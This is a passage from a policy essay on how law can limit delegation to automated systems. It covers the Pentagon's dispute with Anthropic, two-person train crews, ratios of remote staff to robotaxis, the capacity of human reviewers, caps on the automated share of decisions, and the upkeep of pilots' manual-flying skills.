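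In early 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two safeguards, and that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

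Anthropic challenged the designations under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. The California decision protects a company from punishment for arguing for a limit, but the military can still buy from a competitor that asks for none.

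A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but have no say over a software company's directors. If a supplier could disable a model in the middle of a battle, soldiers' lives might depend on how its executives interpreted a contract. But the supplier may know better than the buyer how often its model fails. The laws the Pentagon offers instead don't specifically prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" permits many of the uses that worried Anthropic.

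Trump's June memorandum makes similar limits much harder to obtain. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this clause is widely considered a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

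A contract would have been a weak limit even if the Pentagon had signed it. To enforce it, the company would have needed to know how the military was using its model, often on classified networks. It would also have needed a workable definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and the example of the scattered tanks shows how uncertain that definition can be. If Claude had ranked the targets and an officer had approved each one within seconds, the Pentagon could have argued that the weapon was not fully autonomous and so did not breach the contract.

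## Two-person train crews and other minimum staffing rules

An inspector can check whether a train has two people on board by counting them, so a staffing minimum is much easier to enforce than a requirement of "meaningful" review or "appropriate" judgement. The most detailed recent example is the American rule on train crews, which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail safety regulator, issued in April 2024. A federal appeals court upheld it in August 2026.

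American trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railroads now run trains with a crew of one.

### How a railroad gets permission to run with one

Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), a train needs at least two crew members unless an exception applies. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes exceptions for some tourist and passenger trains and for trains under the control of a remote operator.

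Small and regional railroads can often run trains with one-person crews just by notifying the FRA. They may continue any one-person freight service that was at least two years old when the rule took effect in June 2024, even if it carries hazardous materials. They may also start new one-person freight service if it doesn't carry hazardous materials. Both require operating rules for accidents and radio contact, and an "alerter" in the locomotive that sounds an alarm if the engineer stops responding, then brakes the train.

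The largest railroads need the FRA's approval before running trains with one person, and so does any railroad that wants to start hauling hazardous materials that way. The railroad files a petition covering 15 topics, including the route, the maximum speed and the hours a person would work alone. It must also list the hazards of removing the second person, calculate the risk of each, and recalculate after adding safeguards. The FRA takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. It approves the petition only if the operation would be "as safe or safer than" one with two people. After approval, the railroad must report safety data every year.

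As with Colorado's rebuttable presumption, the company has to produce the evidence.

The second person may be away from the engineer on a moving train if the two can communicate directly and the second person can still perform "the duties assigned", according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulation. The rule therefore guarantees that two people are on the train, but not that both are watching the track.

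### From Lac-Mégantic to the 2024 rule

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. The engineer had parked it on a slope, set seven hand brakes and left for the night. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later estimated that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes. The Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. Nobody was on board when the train rolled away, so a second person could have helped only earlier, by setting more brakes or objecting to how the train was parked.

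The FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew sizes the following month, but its working group could not agree on any recommendations. In March 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous. In 2019, during Donald Trump's first presidency, it withdrew the proposal because it still lacked such statistics. It also said that a minimum would hold back automation, which could reduce accidents caused by human error, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimums.

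A federal appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* quotes the judges' finding that the FRA had moved from proposing a two-person rule to imposing a one-person rule without following its usual procedures. The court also held that missing data could not justify overriding the states' safety laws. The FRA started again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. It issued the two-person rule in 2024.

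### What the accident data could not settle

The FRA still had no figures comparing one-person and two-person crews. It relied partly on two trends. The rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, and freight trains had grown longer, some to nearly three miles. Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting in the 2026 case, objected that the FRA had not connected either trend to crew size. Both sides agreed that the largest railroads already used at least two people on all their main-line trains, so one-person crews can hardly explain an increase in errors there.

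The railroads argued that the FRA should collect better data before regulating. That would probably have taken a long time, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that trains with two-person crews have one serious accident every 10 million miles, and that trains with one-person crews are twice as dangerous and cover 5 million miles a year. On average, the trains with one-person crews would have one accident a year, but in about 37% of years they would have none. If they were as safe as trains with two-person crews, they would have none in about 61% of years, so a year without accidents would be very weak evidence that they were.

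The available records also provided little evidence about how safely one person could run a three-mile train on a busy main line, because one-person freight services ran on smaller railroads. The FRA's accident form recorded how many crew members were on the train, but not how many were in the controlling cab. In 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FRA add the number in the cab to the form.

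Unions and other supporters of the rule argued from experience, describing conductors who caught an engineer's mistake, helped a sick colleague or opened a blocked crossing for an ambulance. One former engineer told the FRA about a small child who did not react to the train's horn and bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to wave a warning, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

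Such stories can't show how often a second person prevents an accident, and the unions wanted to protect jobs while the railroads wanted to save on wages. But some of the tasks clearly need a second person. Walking the length of a three-mile train takes about an hour, and an engineer working alone has to leave the cab empty to do it. It is reasonable to require a railroad to explain who will set the hand brakes before it removes the person who sets them now.

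The FRA's cost estimate is less convincing. It put the cost at $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for seeking or keeping permission to run trains with one person, and left out the wages railroads would have saved by cutting crews. The court's majority accepted the omission, partly because railroads could still apply to make the cuts. Judge Branch would have struck the rule down over it, and she seems right on the economics, because if the rule stops a railroad from dropping a crew member, that person's wages are a cost of the rule.

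Some commenters warned that higher costs would push freight onto lorries, which may be less safe than trains. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, the FRA replied that the rule's costs were too low for that to happen. This reply depends on the accuracy of the underlying cost estimate.

### The rule's fate in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration chose to defend the rule, which it had inherited from President Biden. At a hearing in June 2025, the FRA's lawyers argued alongside the rail union SMART-TD (2025). The court upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, and the engineers' union BLET gave the administration "full credit". The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, written by an opponent of the rule, lists a rehearing by the full court and an appeal to the Supreme Court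 as likely next steps.

The agency has reversed its position twice and could do so again, so both sides have also turned to Congress. A House bill from September 2025 would void the rule, according to congress.wiki's *Train Crew Choice Act*. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54–11 for a rail safety amendment that would require two-person crews by statute. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that Trump backed the amendment while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. The full House had not voted on the amended bill by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress, according to Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

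*Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026) applies only to the largest railroads and requires one certified engineer and one certified conductor. Its exceptions include helper locomotives and some existing one-person services, but none covers trains of 7,500 feet or more or trains with a large hazardous cargo. Railroads could still seek a waiver under existing law, which requires the waiver to be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". The FRA had replaced that safety standard with "as safe or safer" in its own rule because it wanted a clearer baseline.

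### Two pilots, one of them asleep

Airliners in Europe must carry at least two pilots, and long flights carry more so that they can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other stays at the controls, so that airlines could use two pilots on flights that now need three. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying might fall asleep or become ill, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. The resting pilot would need time to wake up properly before taking over.

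Both pilots would be on the aircraft throughout, so a rule that counted only people on board would permit the arrangement. Passengers' safety here depends on the number of pilots at the controls, which an airline can record almost as easily as the number on board.

Even a minimum number of people in the cockpit can leave only one who is able to fly the aircraft. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. EASA then recommended that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot stepped out, a flight attendant could take the second place. The attendant could open the door or raise the alarm, but could not fly the aircraft. EASA relaxed the recommendation the following year and let airlines assess the risk themselves.

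### A job for every new crane

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a limit on automation through bargaining. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed the ports for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract rules out fully automated terminals but lets employers introduce partly automated equipment. According to press reports, employers promised at least one new job for each crane they add.

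A promise of this kind protects jobs more than it protects human decision-making. Software could choose where each container goes and move it most of the way there while the additional worker did something else on the quay. But the contract may preserve some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose, because a staffing minimum keeps workers legally necessary even after machines can do their jobs. A railroad that must put two people on a train, for example, still has to bargain with its crews.

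That leverage harms others, including customers who pay more for shipping and workers elsewhere whose employers depend on the ports. A government that wants to preserve it should probably say openly that the aim is to protect workers' power, because a safety argument will fail once the machine is demonstrably safer.

### When a required driver could make the roads less safe

California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human operator in heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. Supporters of such laws, including the Teamsters union, argue that someone must be able to take over when the software fails, and they want to protect drivers' jobs.

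There is now strong evidence against the safety argument for requiring operators in robotaxis. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported by Fortune in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Paying operators would remove much of the saving from driverless taxis, so the company would presumably offer fewer rides. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 injury crashes and Waymo's cars 18. If half the miles went back to human drivers, there would be 50 crashes on those miles and 9 on the rest. Even if operators prevented all 9, the remaining 50 would far exceed the 18 expected without operators. In this example, operators who prevented every crash in Waymo's cars would improve safety only if the rule sent fewer than 18% of the miles back to human drivers.

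Some passengers might take a bus instead, which would weaken the argument. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about heavy lorries or companies with worse software, so it is a better reason to reject a general staffing requirement for robotaxis than to reject the California bills. A person in the car could still help in unusual situations. California barred Waymo from freeways in November after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. A driver would probably have stopped, although Waymo says nobody was hurt. Remote staff might provide some of the same help at lower cost, if none of them has too many vehicles to watch.

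An operator also has to pay attention. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months earlier, and a second person might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian. A law requiring one human operator would not have changed this, because the car already had one.

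### When the work goes and the seat stays

Diesel locomotives had no need for the firemen who tended the boilers on steam locomotives, but union agreements and state laws kept firemen on many American diesels for decades. The unions argued that firemen served as lookouts and could help the engineer. In 1963 an arbitration board that Congress set up allowed the railroads to phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels.

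The conductor's job could shrink in the same way. American railroads now use Positive Train Control, which automatically stops trains to prevent certain collisions and derailments. The FRA identified eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform, but some of those could be automated too. For example, firefighters told the FRA that a one-person crew might fail to pass on what a burning train was carrying, and the House amendment would require the largest railroads to provide that information electronically in real time. The law would still require a conductor, but there would be one less reason to have one, and conductors might lose skills they no longer used.

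Requiring a minimum number of staff does not give them the authority to overrule an AI system. If a bank had to keep ten loan officers on duty, an inspector could verify compliance in minutes, but all ten could spend the day confirming the system's refusals. To limit delegation, the law would also have to specify what the required staff do, what they may stop and how much time they have.

The House amendment would do this for one task by forbidding railroads from limiting the time an employee needs to inspect a car, a locomotive or its brakes for compliance with safety law. Such a provision protects the inspection as well as the inspector's job. An equivalent for insurers would be hard to reconcile with Cigna's review time of 1.2 seconds per claim. But the provision is harder to enforce than a minimum crew size, because a railroad could discourage slow inspections without setting a time limit.

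## Caps and ratios: how many machines one person may supervise

An overseer ratio ties the number of supervisors to the number of machines, so a company that doubles its fleet must double its supervisors. A two-person crew rule, by contrast, requires two people whether a train is short or three miles long. Driverless vehicles are the simplest case for a ratio because an inspector can count them.

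### One officer for three taxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a driver or safety officer on board every self-driving bus and, in principle, every self-driving lorry. Only fully autonomous taxis may run without one. If the city government approves, a company may supervise these taxis remotely in designated areas, with at least one safety officer for every three taxis. The officers must know the routes and be able to take control of a taxi in an emergency.

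The guidelines don't explain why the number is three. According to China Daily (2024), Li Bin of the ministry's highway research institute said the guidelines took account of different commercial models. Human Progress, a website that is optimistic about technology, attributed the ratio to worries about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, and added that the requirement had since loosened.

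The guidelines also don't specify whether the ratio applies to all officers employed or only to those on duty. A company with 300 taxis and 100 officers working in three equal shifts would employ one officer for every three taxis but have only one on duty for every nine.

American drone law is stricter by default. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under the current rules, known as Part 107, a pilot or a team of observers must keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. A pilot also needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time.

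In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. One "flight coordinator" could monitor several aircraft at once, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate each proposal to fly multiple drones individually, and that companies with larger fleets could need a certificate instead of a simpler permit. The U.S. Department of Transportation justified the proposal as a predictable route to safe, scalable drone services.

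Case-by-case approval lets the FAA allow more drones per person on an empty pipeline route than over a suburb. But the agency must judge each case, which is slower and harder for outsiders to check than applying a published number. The FAA's deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026, and the rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

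### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars. If the whole fleet were on the road, China's ratio would require 1,000 people.

But a Chinese safety officer must be able to take over the car, while Waymo's assistants only respond to a car's requests for help. They might suggest a path around an obstacle, for instance, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. Most exchanges last seconds, and the assistant then takes the next request from any car in the fleet.

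Sharing assistants this way makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. If 1,000 officers each watched three particular cars, the chance that at least one officer had two or more cars needing help at any moment would be about one in four. In a shared pool, about 30 of the 3,000 cars would need help at a time, so 70 assistants would almost always be enough.

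But one event can make many cars need help at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic lights out across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If all those stops had happened together and each had taken an assistant two minutes, 70 assistants would have needed about 45 minutes to deal with them. Copies of the same AI model are likely to have trouble with the same thing at the same time, so a ratio based on an average day can leave too few people to help in an emergency.

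California's rules of April 2026 concentrate on who the remote staff are and how fast they respond. Companies must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) who their remote staff are, train them, and make sure they can immobilise a car. Since July, remote staff have had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. A company can meet that limit with any number of people, and an inspector can test it by phoning. But the limit doesn't ensure that the car is moved, and it doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves. The DMV can also restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If the company kept the same staff, a smaller fleet would have more people per car.

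Zoox, a robotaxi company, already does something similar voluntarily. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, replied that a lorry should pull over safely by itself if nobody answers its request. Zoox replied that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will put fewer cars into service, bring in more staff or pass work to another centre. A regulator could require every company to do what Zoox does. The number of cars per person would then fall whenever the queue of requests grew, without anyone having to pick a ratio in advance.

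### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also treated its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, although the available figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 operators imply about 43 vehicles per operator. It argued that publishing such data would help competitors, and that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves.

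We can't tell whether one person for every 43 cars is enough without knowing how many requests for help the cars send. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week in February, so 70 people on duty around the clock had roughly 106 seconds for each ride. That is plenty if most rides produce no requests, but not if a typical ride produces ten.

Companies can also count interventions in different ways. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out that a former Waymo remote operator reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, while the company reported only 21 "disengagements" of its software in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. California has since stopped collecting disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary interventions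 and gave little useful information about safety.

A ratio would also have to distinguish between types of staff. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. An operator who is driving one car can't assist others. California defines remote drivers and remote assistants separately, so it could set a different ratio for each.

Even a strict ratio would not determine which decisions reach a human. Waymo's assistants do not monitor the cars' driving for mistakes, and a car that does not detect its own error may never request help. The assistants can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey plans a bill that would address where remote staff work, their qualifications, delays in their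 connection to the cars, and reporting. If the reporting covers how often staff intervene, it would probably do more to make a ratio possible than any number Congress could choose now.

### How many decisions a person can examine

For decisions such as loan refusals, a regulator can calculate how much human review is possible. Suppose a firm has *H* reviewers, each of whom spends *T* seconds a day reviewing. If the firm makes *D* decisions a day and a proper examination takes *t* seconds, the share it can examine is:

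*HT* / (*Dt*)

A result above 1 means the firm has spare capacity.

A reviewer who spends six hours a day (21,600 seconds) examining decisions, at 60 seconds each, can examine 360 a day. A firm that makes one million decisions a day would need about 2,800 reviewers to examine them all. The table gives the number of reviewers for other review times, including the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, and for ten times the volume.

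| Time per decision | Reviewers for 1 million decisions a day | Reviewers for 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2,778 | 27,778 |
| 5 seconds | 232 | 2,315 |
| 1.2 seconds | 56 | 556 |

Six hours is a cautious estimate of the working day. Remote assistants at May Mobility, another driverless-car company, work 6 hours and 55 minutes excluding breaks, and Tesla's typically work seven and a half hours. With Tesla's hours, the firm would need about 2,200 reviewers instead of 2,800. Cutting the review time from 60 seconds to 5 has a much larger effect, so firms would argue most about the review time.

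Suppose the firm's volume rises tenfold but it keeps the same 2,778 reviewers. They could examine a random tenth of the decisions for a minute each, or approve all of them in six seconds each. A rule requiring sign-off on every decision pushes the firm towards the six-second approvals. The random sample would reveal far more about how often the AI is wrong, but nine out of ten people would get a decision that nobody had looked at.

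If the law guarantees everyone a real review, the formula caps the number of decisions a firm can issue. At a minute per decision, a firm with 100 reviewers could issue no more than 36,000 a day. A regulator could check this from the firm's payroll, rota and total number of decisions, without examining individual cases.

The regulator would still have to choose the minimum time. It could time careful reviewers on a sample of real cases and set separate minimums for, say, credit cards and mortgages. A firm might object, often correctly, that many of its cases are easy. Applying the minimum to a weekly average would partly address this, because reviewers could spend ten seconds on an obvious case and five minutes on a difficult one.

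Review also costs far more, relative to the money at stake, for some decisions than for others. If a reviewer costs £180 a day, a one-minute review costs 50p. That is trivial beside the plumber's £8,000 loan, but it could be more than a shop earns on a £3 card payment that a bank's software checks for fraud.

### Capping the automated share

A government could instead limit the share of a firm's decisions that AI makes. This would address Kulveit and colleagues' worry more directly than the other limits, because it concerns how much a whole organisation delegates. But it would also give firms a strong reason to change how they count decisions.

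Suppose a rule caps automated decisions at 50% of a bank's total, and the bank makes 600 automated decisions a day and 400 human ones. Its automated share is 60%, which is over the cap. The bank then starts to log each human decision as two decisions, one for assessing the customer's income and another for approving or refusing the loan. It now records 800 human decisions and 600 automated ones, so its automated share falls to about 43%. That puts the bank under the cap, although the same people and software are doing the same work.

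The bank could also record a batch of automated refusals as a single decision. Or it could have staff approve 200 changes of address each day, which would bring its share down from 60% to 50%.

To prevent this, the regulator would have to define what counts as one decision. Counting each customer's application as one decision would stop the bank from counting its internal steps. But if an officer approves the plumber's loan and an AI sets the interest rate, the rule would still have to specify whether the decision was human, automated or half of each. The regulator would also need a test for whether the 400 "human" decisions were really human, the same problem Colorado and the European courts have struggled with.

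Counting every decision equally also gives a small overdraft the same weight as a mortgage, which matters more. Suppose the bank's 600 automated decisions concern overdrafts of £500 and its 400 human ones concern mortgages of £200,000. By number, the automated share is 60%. If a mortgage counts as five overdrafts, it is 23%. If decisions are weighted by the amount of money, it is less than 0.4%, and the bank could automate every overdraft decision without approaching the cap. But weighting by money can understate the harm of refusing an overdraft, which might leave a poor customer unable to pay the rent.

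Whoever sets the weights therefore largely sets the limit. The bank knows most about its decisions, but it has a reason to give a low weight to whatever it wants to automate. A legislature has the best claim to decide what matters to people, but it can't keep revising a list of thousands of decision types. The most workable arrangement is probably for the legislature to name a few broad classes of decision and for a regulator to assign their weights, leaving the firm no discretion. Industry would lobby over the classes, but it would have to do so in public.

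Weights also let a firm automate serious decisions by having people handle more trivial ones. If refusing cancer treatment counted as 100 routine claims, an insurer could automate one refusal by having staff handle 100 more routine claims. The law would do better to reserve the most serious decisions for people and apply the cap only to the rest.

Even then, the firm would choose which decisions to leave to its staff. It might give them the easy cases, where human judgement adds least, or those where mistakes wouldn't hurt the firm. A share cap would keep people making decisions but would do little to put them where they are most useful.

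### Why agents are hard to count

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a payment system, are hard to regulate by number because several can be combined into one. Suppose a rule requires one supervisor for every ten agents. A bank runs 40 agents that each handle 100 loan applications a day, so it employs four supervisors. If its engineers combine them into a single agent that handles all 4,000 applications, the bank needs only one supervisor.

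A firm can get around a per-agent limit by splitting the work among more agents. If no agent may spend more than £10,000 a day, a firm that wants to spend £100,000 can run ten. Some agents also start temporary helpers for part of a task and shut them down seconds later, so an inspector who counts the agents twice, a minute apart, might get very different numbers.

In its 2025 *Work Trend Index*, Microsoft urged companies to find the right "human-agent ratio" for their teams to balance oversight with efficiency. Managers can use such a ratio for planning because they have no reason to cheat, but it would be a poor basis for a law because the company would decide what counted as one agent.

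Proposals to identify or register agents are more promising. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses systems that would give agents identities and link them to the person or company behind them. Such a register wouldn't settle how many agents a firm has, but it could make the number matter less. For example, a bank could apply one daily spending limit to all the agents linked to a customer, so that splitting one agent into ten wouldn't get around the limit. The customer could still set up ten companies, so the register would also have to record who owned them.

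### A ratio that the exchange calculates

Stock exchanges already limit automated activity using a unit that traders can't define for themselves. Trading software can send thousands of orders and cancel nearly all of them, which can overload an exchange's systems. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, exchanges must be able to limit the ratio of a trader's unexecuted orders to completed trades.

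The European Commission's 2016 regulation applying this rule counted every message that submits, changes or cancels an order, with exceptions for events such as a lost connection. The exchange divides the number of messages by the number of trades and subtracts one. A firm that sends 10,000 messages and completes 100 trades in a share has a ratio of 99, which breaks the limit if the exchange's maximum for that share is 50.

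The firm can't log one message as two or report a thousand as a batch, because every message arrives on the exchange's own computers. But it could split each of its 100 trades into ten smaller ones. It would then have 1,000 trades and perhaps 10,900 messages, and its ratio would fall to about 10. To guard against this, the regulation also required a ratio based on volume. Splitting a trade of 1,000 shares into ten trades of 100 doesn't change that ratio, because the total volume stays the same.

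Exchanges choose the maximum themselves and earn fees from active traders, so they have some reason to set it high. The ratio also limits order traffic rather than delegation, so a firm whose software makes every trading decision can easily comply if it cancels few orders.

The method could still work for limits on delegation if the regulator counted something that has to leave the firm. For example, a state could require insurers to file every refusal with its insurance regulator, along with the licence number of the doctor who signed it. The regulator could then count refusals per doctor without relying on the insurer's records. The Cigna medical director who refused about 60,000 claims in a month would have appeared in that count with nearly 2,900 refusals per working day, about eight times as many as one person can examine at a minute each.

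## Manual flying and rules that keep human skills in use

A company can employ all the supervisors a ratio requires and still have nobody who can do the work without the machine. A loan officer who hasn't assessed an application unaided for five years will struggle to explain why a score is wrong, and a bank that employs only such officers can't switch the system off. A proficiency requirement limits delegation indirectly, by keeping staff skilled enough to overrule the system or work without it. It also keeps some of the work manual, because staff need the practice.

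Airlines have worked on this problem for decades. Pilots fly with automation engaged 90–95% of the time, according to *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association. On a two-hour flight, that leaves 6 to 12 minutes of flying by hand, mostly at take-off and landing, and only one of the two pilots has the controls.

### Two crashes

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. The readings recovered within about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the pilots had left its nose and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and lost lift. The crew never recovered from the stall, despite repeated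 warnings, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two co-pilots at the controls had not trained for manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly in clear weather and crashed short of the runway, killing three people. The pilots thought the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, was maintaining their speed, but it had stopped doing so after one of them changed its settings. Investigators concluded that the crew had misunderstood the automation, monitored the airspeed poorly and failed to abandon the landing properly, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

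More practice at flying by hand might have saved the Air France flight. The Asiana pilots also needed to notice that the automation had stopped doing a job they had left to it, and a rule that only counted hours of hand-flying would not test that skill.

### What American airlines must do, and what they are free to ignore

Six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned airlines of a rise in manual handling errors. It "encouraged" them to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand but did not require it.

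The inspector general's auditors then visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, and one of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, though its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such conditions. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch the autopilot on as soon as they can during graded checks to reduce the chance of a mistake, so an airline could certify its pilots' skills with tests that the autopilot had partly flown.

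The binding duties come mainly from a training rule that the FAA issued in November 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to follow. eCFR's *Pilots* requires every airline pilot to train in an advanced simulator for flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that began the Air France accident. Pilots must also practise slow flight, flying departures and arrivals by hand, and recovering from stalls, bounced landings and "upsets", in which the aircraft has tipped or slowed dangerously.

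Two older rules keep a little manual flying in ordinary service. Pilots may not engage the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the FAA has approved a lower height. They must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, although simulator landings can count.

The rest is advice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggested that pilots periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps whole flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which states that it lacks the force of law, repeated the suggestion. It also warned that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are so familiar that they may not measure skill. It proposed surprises as a better test, or tasks such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

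So an airline can comply with the law while telling its pilots to use the autopilot for nearly all of every passenger flight. The inspector general had asked for standards to determine whether pilots got enough practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its training rule, but the auditors replied that the agency had not shown how the rule would give pilots enough practice.

Europe has not gone further. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revised bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, only recommends manual flying practice, and the agency judged that the danger did not warrant a mandatory directive. It was also warier than the FAA about hand-flying with passengers on board and wanted airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. European airlines' policies range from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect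 it whenever possible below a certain height.

The share of flying that pilots must do themselves may shrink again. In October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for approving an automated take-off system on an Embraer passenger jet. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) describes the system as the first of its kind. Take-off is one of the few phases of flight that pilots still routinely fly by hand.

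### Ten hours a month

A regulator could set a quota for manual flying, but in both 2017 and 2022 the FAA advised airlines against quotas such as "at least 10 hours/month" unless scientific evidence supports them.

Some arithmetic supports the FAA's caution. Consider a pilot who flies 70 hours a month and has the controls for half of them. A monthly minimum of ten hours by hand would be 29% of those 35 hours, when the usual figure is 5–10%. Long-haul pilots could hardly comply, because airlines generally require the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly closer together. A pilot who was three hours short near the end of the month might hand-fly when tired or in bad weather. Another could log easy hours on calm days by following the flight director, a display that shows where to point the aircraft.

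A quota of manually flown arrivals would work better. A regulator could require each pilot to fly, say, two arrivals every three months without the autopilot or flight director, and let the captain choose suitable days. Aircraft already record which systems are on, so an inspector could check compliance from those records alone.

Those same records currently discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), which covers a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines, reports that some pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear small deviations will show up in the airline's data monitoring. The respondents disagreed about making practice mandatory. A duty to practise might at least protect these pilots if airlines did not treat minor deviations on a practice arrival as misconduct.

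### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots still handled the controls mostly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

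Casner and colleagues tested the pilots at one point in their careers and did not measure how fast such cognitive skills eroded, so an FAA document overstates the result when it summarises the study as finding that they "erode quickly if not practiced". The result is still a good reason to count arrivals flown without the flight director instead of hours at the controls, because a pilot who follows the flight director by hand practises the manual skill, which lasts, but leaves much of the thinking to the machine.

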